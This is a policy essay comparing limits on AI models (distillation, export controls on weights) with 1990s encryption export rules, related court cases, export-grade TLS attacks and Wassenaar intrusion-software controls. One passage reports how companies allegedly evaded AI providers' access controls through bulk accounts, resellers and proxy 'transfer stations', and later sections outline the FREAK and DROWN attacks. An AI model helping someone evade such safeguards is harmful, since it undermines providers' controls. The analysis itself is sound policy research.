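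Whether a lead like this protects anyone depends on the type of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders with the better model can repair flaws before attackers find them, provided they install the repairs in time. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so when a better model exists elsewhere. Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are getting cheaper too. Lower prices may well reduce the threat to the leading companies' sales, but they won't win over an attacker who wants a model without safeguards.

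Distillation also fits the argument poorly. Pilz, Heim and Brown's two effects come from efficiency gains that everyone can use with their own compute, but a follower that trains on the leader's answers benefits directly from the leader's spending, and the leader gets nothing comparable in return. The 4.2-year lead in the example is much longer than any measured lag of open-weight models. Distillation could be one reason the measured lags are shorter, though some of the companies that publish weights also have large budgets.

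### Attempts to stop distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. That April, the House of Representatives' select committee on China called it highly likely that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed some 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

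In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies said that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation was the core of the six companies' development strategy.

According to the agencies, the companies gained access in several ways. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers that strip out information about the user. They also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around the ban on customers in China. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

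The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used, but it omits the account records that outsiders would need to check this. It names Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025 and the other two models came out after mid-2025. They could at most have contributed to later versions. The agencies also state that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so Fable 5's answers could have helped with the last stages of training but hardly with pre-training.

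DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's web data would have contained some AI-generated text. R1-Zero improved through reinforcement learning, which shows that a developer can produce strong reasoning without copying it from a teacher model.

According to the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot responded that Kimi K3 improved because of original work on the model's architecture, including a new optimiser and new attention mechanisms. Even if this is true, distillation may also have contributed, because architecture affects how efficiently a model learns, while distillation supplies material for it to learn from.

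She Zongming offers a better test. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, China's developers released only smaller, faster models for about two months, which many people took as proof that they depended on copying. Then Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced the gap to the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index from 12 points to 3. So the defences did not stop Chinese progress, at least over a few months. But Moonshot may have collected its data earlier or bypassed the defences, and the result can't show how much faster the company would have progressed with free access.

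Providers first controlled who could open an account. In April 2025, OpenAI started requiring identity documents from organisations that wanted to use some of its models, and that September Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. The three agencies now advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and for subscriptions with improbably heavy use. They also want providers to compare the suspicious activity they see, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If a provider wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers without being told why.

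Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which many ordinary developers would exceed. A provider therefore has to compare accounts and recognise that thousands of them belong to the same customer. It has a fair chance of doing so when a company wants millions of answers, but the final *s1* dataset contained only 1,000 examples, and no provider could pick out a customer who asked for so few.

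The law does little to prevent distillation so far. The agencies' recommendations are not binding. Distillation breaches the providers' terms of use, but an American company would struggle to enforce a contract against a firm whose staff and assets are in China. Export controls apply to listed items, and an answer to a coding question is not normally one of them. In January 2025, shortly after R1 came out, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Such a ban would make this kind of distillation illegal, but providers would still have to work out who was behind each account.

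Even if developers had perfect control over who held accounts, some teacher models would still be available. One of the models on the agencies' list for Moonshot is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published in 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. Moonshot could download it and generate as many answers as its own chips allowed, without sending OpenAI any queries.

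## Limits on encryption strength, 1992 to 2000

Governments tried to control easily copied software long before anyone could download a capable AI model. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The United States classed encryption as a munition, alongside weapons, and from 1992 gave quick export approval only to products with short keys. It raised the limit on key length in stages and largely dropped it in January 2000. The controls did little to stop people determined to use strong encryption, but for several years they helped keep it out of the software most people used.

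### What the 40-bit rule covered

The State Department licensed exports of munitions, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised it on encryption. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* why these licences suited commercial software badly. An exporter had to name the final customer, but software companies often sold through dealers who didn't know who the buyers were or wouldn't say. Approval could take months. Officials could also refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

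In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed to make mass-market software easier to export. Such software could move to the Commerce Department's lighter rules if it used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had requested, lists further conditions. The software had to prevent customers from altering the encryption. Keys for public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, were limited to 512 bits. This limit was higher because public keys need many more bits than ordinary keys for the same strength.

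To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and compared the encrypted result with the correct answer. It also controlled software that had no encryption of its own but let customers add it. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get licences for stronger products.

The study committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread but wanted to delay it. Licensing also gave the government detailed knowledge of commercial products and some influence over their design.

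### How long a key lasts

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A computer that tries a million keys a second takes about 13 days to try every 40-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has 56-bit keys, and trying all of those at the same speed takes about 2,300 years. For 128-bit keys it takes about 10^25 years. On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search.

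At the time, one expensive computer could test nearly a million keys a second. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used an $83,000 graphics computer to test 830,000 keys a second and found a 40-bit key in eight days. The previous summer, Damien Doligez of the French institute INRIA had also taken eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He recovered the name and address in a test order sent to Netscape's online shop.

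The 2,300-year search for a DES key can be shortened by dividing the keys among thousands of chips. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, announced a machine that did this. It cost less than $250,000, tested 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed it could try every 56-bit key in nine and a half days and every 40-bit key in 12.5 seconds. American officials had been claiming that multimillion-dollar computer networks would need months to break one DES message.

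Six months later, as EFF's *Cracking DES* recounts, volunteers connected their computers to the machine for another attempt. The combined network of nearly 100,000 personal computers found the key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

### Clipper, key recovery and the end of the limit

The United States never restricted encryption at home, but it promoted products that let the authorities read encrypted messages. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, and officials feared that such phones would become common and make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a classified algorithm and 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen in.

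Almost all the written comments opposed Clipper, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), but the government adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few other buyers wanted it, and most observers considered it a failure.

The administration then proposed that private "trusted third parties" should hold the spare keys. It first called this key escrow and later, when that name became unpopular, key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) describes how the administration used export policy to promote it. New rules in December 1996 moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. They could also export 56-bit products without it for two years, if they committed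 to developing key recovery in that time. Licences lasted six months, and officials renewed them only for companies that kept to their timetable.

Many businesses saw the value of a spare key for stored files, in case an employee lost the original. They had much less use for one that unlocked messages in transit, and they objected to the government deciding who could hold it. American companies feared that foreign customers would refuse to buy products that US agencies could unlock. In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh proposed requiring manufacturers to build key recovery into products sold in the United States, but the administration did not change its policy.

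In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late", because customers had come to expect 128-bit keys. Longer keys cost no more to use, so customers had no reason to accept shorter ones.

Next the administration tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had been free to export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 they agreed to control such software if its keys were longer than 64 bits, and to free all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the change as closing loopholes. But each member still applied the controls in its own way. European governments also grew suspicious of American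 motives after a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an interception network led by the United States and Britain that targeted commercial communications. Diffie and Landau think this did much to turn European policy away from the American position.

Pressure to relax the controls was also growing in Congress. By 1999 a House bill to do so had 257 co-sponsors, more than half the chamber, although two of the five committees that handled it had rewritten it to strengthen the president's power to restrict exports. The administration announced its own liberalisation that September, which let it keep control of the details.

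Under the rules of 14 January 2000, a company could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers after a technical review, except in embargoed countries. Foreign governments could buy retail products on the same terms, but sales of most other encryption products to them required a licence. That July, after the European Union removed most of its internal controls, the United States dropped the licence requirement for government buyers in the EU and eight other countries.

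Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal partly to the internet, which made businesses want encryption and made software harder to stop at a border. Open-source programs made control harder still because volunteers in many countries wrote them, so there was often no manufacturer to license. The armed forces also had reason to want change, because they hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies were reluctant to build strong encryption into products they could not export.

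The government kept its right to review products and to see who bought some of them, but it refused very little. In fiscal year 2000, which included the last months of the old rules, it processed 1,094 licence applications and denied nine.

### Encryption from other countries

Opponents of the controls argued that anyone abroad could already get strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167, about a fifth, used algorithms stronger than DES. The United Kingdom had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

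The survey updated a list of 656 products that the company Trusted Information Systems had compiled up to December 1997. Hoffman and colleagues posted requests for information on mailing lists and internet newsgroups, and searched trade magazines and company websites. They found 149 more products in three weeks, so the total was probably too low. But an industry coalition lobbying against the controls paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software.

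Counting products also reveals little about how many people used them or how secure they were. The National Research Council's committee had examined product literature from an earlier version of the list and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted single-character keys, and an Israeli one accepted keys of zero length. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all the products but had obtained fewer than 10% of them. The weaknesses the committee found mean that some products with strong algorithms gave weak protection. They do not show that foreign buyers were worse off, because the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average.

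The limit created business for foreign suppliers, including Brokat, a German firm in the 1999 survey. Founded in 1994, Brokat sold software that raised the security of an American browser from the 40 bits allowed for export to 128 bits while a customer was using an online bank. A US advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They collected about 600 products by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 products from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Advertised strength was similar across countries, and many products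 used the Advanced Encryption Standard, which Belgian researchers designed and the United States adopted to replace DES.

The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 does not show that the supply shrank, because both totals are lower bounds and very few products appear on both lists. Schneier and colleagues suggest that worldwide downloads had reduced the need for so many separate products. They were also arguing about a different policy, the laws several governments were then considering to require "back doors" that would let the authorities read encrypted data. Their survey is better evidence that people could avoid a national back-door law than that the 1990s export limits had failed.

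### Determined users and default products

Both surveys show that someone who wanted strong encryption could find it, but the National Research Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing its use worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and a January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. The foreign products were mostly separate security tools, which people had to find, install and learn to use.

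Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls, but they write that the policy was "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", both abroad and at home. A typical American computer company depended on foreign sales. It could build a version with stronger encryption for domestic customers, but then it would have to support two products that worked together, and its foreign customers would know they were getting the inferior one. Few customers chose software mainly for its security, so most companies sold the weaker version everywhere.

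Netscape made two versions of its browser. The version sold in shops had 128-bit encryption, while the one offered online had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Downloading was more convenient, so most Americans used the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother.

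Diffie and Landau had a reason to emphasise the effect at home, since weaker security for Americans was one of their main complaints. The committee was more cautious. Encryption was also rare in the United States, where it was legal at any strength, so lack of interest probably explained some of the low use abroad. But the export rules had weakened American products too, so the comparison is imperfect, and nobody has separated the effect of the rules from that of low interest.

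The value of this delay depended on whose messages the government wanted to read. An intelligence agency that intercepts large volumes of traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out that even 40-bit encryption would seriously interfere with this sorting if enough people used it. If hardly anyone encrypts, the agency can read most traffic and knows to record the few messages that are encrypted. Keeping encryption out of ordinary products therefore helped the NSA even when some of its targets had strong encryption.

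The controls could do much less about a determined adversary. The committee reported that major powers made their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice. Supporters of key recovery replied that drug traffickers and terrorists would still have to deal with banks and airlines, and that criminals had kept using telephones despite decades of wiretapping. A weak default does catch a few careless criminals. Schneier and colleagues concede the same about back doors, but add that careless criminals tend to make other mistakes that get them caught.

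### Export-grade encryption in 2015 and 2016

Many websites still accepted weak "export-grade" encryption in 2015, after the law that led to it had ended. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the site chooses one. In the 1990s, designers included export-grade methods among the options so that American sites could communicate with the export versions of browsers.

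An attack called FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015, exploited sites that still supported export-grade encryption. The attacker has to control part of the network between the browser and the site, such as a wireless router. The browser asks for strong encryption, but the attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption. The site replies with a 512-bit public key. The browser should reject this key because it didn't ask for export-grade encryption, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker breaks the key, reads the traffic and forges the messages that would have revealed the change. Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) puts the cost of breaking such a key at about $100.

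Logjam, announced that May, downgraded connections in the same way but used a flaw in the protocol itself, so correctly written browsers were vulnerable too. It attacked a different method of agreeing on a key, which depends on a large prime number. Attackers needed about a week of computing for each 512-bit prime and could then break a connection using that prime in less than a minute. Most of the affected sites used the same prime.

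The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, worked against connections that used strong encryption, without needing to downgrade them. The attacker recorded a connection, then sent specially designed requests to a server that used the same private key and still supported SSLv2, a protocol from 1995. SSLv2's export-grade methods sent all but 40 bits of each secret key unencrypted, so the attacker could search for the rest and use the server's replies to decrypt the recording.

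The table gives the share of web servers that were vulnerable when researchers announced each attack. The FREAK figures come from Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), the Logjam figures from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), and the DROWN figures from Adrian's retrospective. Browser-trusted sites are those whose certificates browsers accept as genuine.

| Attack | Browser-trusted sites | Top million domains | All secure web servers |
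|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% | No figure |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 22% | 25% | 33% |

These figures are shares of servers that an attacker could have exploited, and they do not measure how many people lost data. FREAK also required a bug in the visitor's browser. Many operators fixed FREAK quickly, and the share of trusted sites open to it fell to 6.5% within about a week. Operators were slower to fix DROWN, and 16% of trusted sites were still vulnerable after almost four weeks.

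Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers designed the protocol in the mid-1990s. That is probably right, but the regulations were not responsible for everything that followed. Companies could export strong encryption from January 2000, but site operators left the old methods switched on for another 15 years. The usual advice was to support every method in case some visitor needed it, and few people saw any harm in keeping methods that modern browsers never requested.

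### How far the comparison with AI holds

Encryption and AI models differ most before release, in the resources needed to develop them. A programmer needed only an ordinary computer and published algorithms to write strong encryption. Philip Zimmermann wrote the email program PGP with no previous experience in the field. The government therefore had no scarce input to control, whereas training a model like Grok-3 would take an estimated 260 million H100-hours. For this reason, the failure to contain encryption is weak evidence that governments cannot regulate large training runs.

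The encryption case is much better evidence about what happens after a developer publishes a model. The National Research Council's committee warned that one program taken abroad could "serve as the seed for an unlimited number of reproductions". A file of model weights can be copied in the same way, although running the largest models takes far more hardware than encrypting a message, which needed only a personal computer.

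Encryption also mainly protects the person using it. A rule that weakened it exposed law-abiding customers to thieves but not the people who ignored the rule. A frontier model can help its user attack somebody else, so restricting it may protect people who never use it. The difference is smaller in cybersecurity, where keeping a model from defenders would leave them more exposed to attack, much as the 40-bit browser did to its users.

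Like the key-length limit, safeguards in the most popular AI models apply to the default product. They can stop casual misuse, since many people will not bother to find and run another model. But the NSA could benefit from weak encryption defaults even if its most careful targets avoided them, because it was reading the traffic of so many others. A government trying to prevent a biological attack benefits much less from safeguards on default products, because one determined person with an unrestricted model may be enough to carry out an attack, and the encryption controls were least effective against determined people. The 1990s are more encouraging for a government that wants to slow the use of AI across a rival's whole economy, since foreign companies took years to offer ordinary software with built-in encryption.

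Technical progress also has opposite effects on the products that the two kinds of limit allow. As computers became faster, a 40-bit key gave less protection, so the products that companies could freely export became less secure, and customers pressed for a higher limit. A fixed compute threshold also weakens with time, but the models below it become more capable, so their users have no reason to complain about the limit.

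## The exemption for published code and model weights

American export controls generally do not cover published material. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not apply to unclassified software or technology that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the rule. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a national laboratory's guide for its staff, lists several ways to publish, including handing out material at an open conference and posting it on a public website.

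An American company can therefore offer a model's weights for download in countries where it could not ship advanced chips. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b this way, and the code for the mini-swe-agent scaffold is also available for download. But the EAR still apply if a company lends weights to approved researchers who may not pass them on, because those weights have not been published.

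Encryption software had no such exemption for most of the 1990s. The disputes over that software are the closest American precedent for restricting a file that its author wants to give away.

### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US law then classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence could be a crime. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, but prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without bringing charges. No court ruled on whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

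In 1995, during the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Source code is the text that programmers write, so anyone abroad could scan the pages, correct the scanning errors and compile a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this in 1997 with a later version, which filled thousands of printed pages.

*Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) describes the rules that made this detour worthwhile. Most open-source software was exempt, but encryption software remained controlled even after publication. Anyone could freely export printed source code, but the same code on a disk or website needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials almost never granted one. The government justified this by saying that it controlled encryption software because of what the software could do, regardless of any information it conveyed.

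### Three lawsuits over source code

Three people challenged these rules under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers their cases up to January 2001.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department for permission to export a book of encryption source code and a diskette containing the same code. The department allowed the book and refused the diskette. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington dismissed Karn's claim that this violated free speech. It held that the government was regulating what a machine could do with the diskette, and that such a rule is valid if it serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The court declined to consider Karn's objection that the algorithms were already widely available abroad, which it regarded as a foreign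 policy dispute. After the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls and also refused a licence, the case returned to the district court, where the judge ordered a hearing on whether the diskette differed from the printed code for someone who wanted a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program without asking for a licence. The district court ruled for him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The panel held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, so export licensing was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. Such a scheme can be lawful if it limits how long the restraint lasts, provides prompt court review and makes the government prove its case there,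 but the panel found none of these safeguards. The dissenting judge replied that the overwhelming majority of people use source code to protect their messages rather than to express ideas, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case with more judges, then sent it back to the panel because the government had changed its rules. The Commerce Department told Bernstein in February 2000 that the new rules allowed the code to go online. A district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce the disputed provisions against Bernstein.

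Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. Officials said the programs needed export licences but a textbook chapter containing encryption code did not. The district court ruled against Junger in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the district court to examine them. It said the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the restriction would reduce them.

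Karn's and Junger's cases were still in the district courts in January 2001, and neither produced another appeals ruling. Of the appeals decisions in the three cases, only the Sixth Circuit's still stands as a ruling on speech, and it establishes only that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether the government may require a licence to publish such code online, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. The cases also left open how much the First Amendment protects object code, which people rarely read.

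### Publication with notice

The rules of January 2000 removed most of the conflict. They created a licence exception for encryption source code that anyone could use commercially without paying a fee or royalty. The notice in the Federal Register (2000) says the exception was partly meant to accommodate open-source development. Programmers could post such code without prior review if they sent the government its web address or a copy by the time it went online.

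The government later dropped the condition about fees. Since 2021 it has required notice only for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The Linux Foundation tells developers that public code using standard methods needs no email notice. Once a developer has sent any required notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats public encryption source code as outside the EAR.

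The notice requirement let officials see what people were publishing but gave them no chance to stop it. A similar requirement for open-weight models would be a small burden on developers. A regulator would learn which models to test, but the tests would come after the first downloads.

### The model-weight control of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the American export control list and set new quotas for chips. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could use an exception if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, officials would deny licences by default. The rule also applied to foreign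 models trained on chips made with American technology.

BIS chose 10^26 because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It feared that a single leak of a more advanced model could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model could do.

The control did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It pointed to small research groups that study safety and small companies that build translation software. Developers could also train a published model further without a licence, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The fixed limit is more than a million times the compute that *s1* used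 for fine-tuning.

A closed model needed a licence only if its training compute was at least 10^26 operations and at least the amount needed to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better open one was free.

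This sensibly accounted for foreign availability but made the control easy to erode, because a developer in any country could loosen it by publishing a strong model. In December 2026, when the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, such a control would have covered little beyond the latest closed models. It might also have stopped covering some models too early, since open models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on unfamiliar tests.

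Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule had "never been enforced". The rescission deleted the list entry for model weights, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule was never enforced, it offers no evidence on how well licensing weights would have worked.

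### Whether weights are speech

If the government restricted the publication of weights, a developer could argue that it was restricting speech. The Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score is the best starting point, since it implies that a work can be expressive even if most people cannot read it. Researchers also use published weights to exchange and check findings. BIS itself acknowledged in 2025 that wide availability lets independent researchers assess a model's risks and work on remedies.

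The comparison is weaker for weights than for source code. A musician can read a score and a programmer can follow source code line by line, but even a model's developers cannot tell what its billions of numbers express by reading them. People learn about a model mostly by running it or probing it with other software. In this way, weights resemble object code more than source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in the online journal *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The dissenting judge's point in Bernstein's case also applies more strongly to weights, because most people who download them want to use the model.

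No court has yet decided whether weights are speech, but treating them as speech would not make them immune from regulation. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could take the same view of a model that helps people attack computer networks. The better argument for limited regulation is that weights have some protection when researchers use them to communicate, but that the government can restrict a dangerous function if it has good evidence. A licensing scheme with firm deadlines and prompt court review would also avoid the faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules.

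### A paper, a scaffold, a dataset and a weight file

The table shows how American export rules apply to four unclassified objects in December 2026.

| Object | After publication | Before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Exempt | Exempt if it reports fundamental research and its authors intend to publish |
| Scaffold source code | Exempt | Usually free to export, unless its function is on the control list or the recipient or use is prohibited |
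| Fine-tuning dataset | Exempt | Usually free to export, but controlled if it is required for a listed item such as a weapon |
| Weight file | Exempt | No general entry for weights, but limits on particular uses and recipients still apply |

The early exemption for research comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). Officials can also impose a licence requirement by writing to one company, as they did to Anthropic about two of its models in June 2026. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that one of the provisions the letter relied on covers items "subject to the EAR". Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so that provision would not cover them. No one has tested whether such a letter could stop a company from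 publishing weights it still holds privately.

Multilateral control lists leave a similar gap. Brockmann notes in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of technology includes technical data such as formulae, tables and models, which could conceivably cover training data and trained AI models. A dataset can be easier to classify than a general algorithm, because how people select and label the data shows what they want the model to do. Many arms makers also commission their own data. General-purpose models are harder to classify, and Brockmann warns that controlling all widely applicable models and data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He suggests new entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, and broader controls on military uses. These would help with specialised private models, but published models would stay exempt unless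 Wassenaar members also narrowed the exemption for information in the public domain.

In the United States, BIS could probably withdraw the exemption for weights by changing its own regulations. Since 2020, it has denied the exemption to files posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make a gun. A ban on publishing weights even to Americans would go beyond export control and need a new law from Congress.

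Restrictions on the other three objects would be harder to defend in court. A research paper is ordinary speech. A scaffold like mini-swe-agent is readable source code, which the Sixth Circuit's ruling protects. The *s1* dataset consists of questions and worked answers that a person can read. Weights have the weakest claim to protection as speech, and they also save the recipient the most expensive part of the work.

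Restricting a file after copies exist can still make it less convenient to obtain. American websites would have to remove it or block foreign visitors, and many companies would stop using it to avoid legal trouble. This could reduce casual use, as with 40-bit browsers. But the restriction would not recover existing copies, and BIS conceded in 2025 that after even one diversion it would be difficult to prevent a set of weights from spreading further.

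A restriction could do more to limit access to models that haven't been published yet, but only if it binds whoever would publish them. The best American open-weight model of late 2026 was much further behind the best closed models than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so stopping American releases would have denied foreign users very little. A ban would also have been hard to justify under the Sixth Circuit's test, because the government would have had to show that the ban reduced the harm even though a stronger Chinese model remained free to download.

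## Controls on hacking software defined by what it does

Regulators can set numerical limits on computer speed, key length and training compute, but hacking tools have no comparable measure. In 2013, after activists and journalists discovered that repressive governments had Western spyware, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control such tools by describing what they do.

### The 2013 wording

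The agreement depended on a definition of "intrusion software", meaning software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or divert another program from its normal path so that it follows outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to study how software works.

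The members controlled any system or program specially designed for the "generation", "operation" or "delivery" of intrusion software, or for "communication with" it, along with the technical information needed to develop such software. They did not control the intrusion software itself. In a spyware company's product, for example, the entry covers the console that a police officer uses to prepare an infected file, send it to a suspect's phone and collect the messages, but not the program that ends up on the phone.

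A British official's slides in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) give two reasons: each instance of intrusion software is different, and anyone who took an infected device such as a laptop abroad might have broken export law without knowing it.

The slides list penetration-testing software and commercial spyware for police as controlled. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a client's network by attacking it, with permission, using much the same methods as criminals. Malware samples and reports to bug-bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, are not controlled. Open-source penetration-testing software is not controlled either, because anything in the public domain is exempt. Many people misunderstood the controls, and the digital-rights group Access Now blamed this partly on the definition of intrusion software being separate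 from the list of controlled items.

### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for exporting hacking tools anywhere except Canada. It allowed almost no exceptions and treated private research on computer vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them as controlled technology. Officials would normally refuse a licence for products that supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. The bureau said it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked for comments.

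It received almost 300. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers in many countries discussed flaws by email, in bug trackers and in person. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reported a flaw to the manufacturer.

BIS had said that researchers could freely send each other malware samples. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that researchers also need to explain how a sample works, and that the proposal controlled much of that explanation. Publishing the explanation would have made it exempt, but manufacturers often let researchers examine a product only if they keep the details secret. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, so even a conversation in the laboratory could have been a deemed export.

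Bratus also listed defensive products that the wording would cover. A malware sandbox runs captured malware in isolation to see what it does, so its makers design it to communicate with intrusion software. Some tools that search for flaws generate a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that existing protections do not block it.

EFF argued that the American proposal went much further than Britain's version of the same controls. That was a fair criticism of the policy on zero-days, which BIS had added itself. But the phrase about communicating with intrusion software came from Wassenaar, so BIS could not fix the whole problem by redrafting its own rule. BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate.

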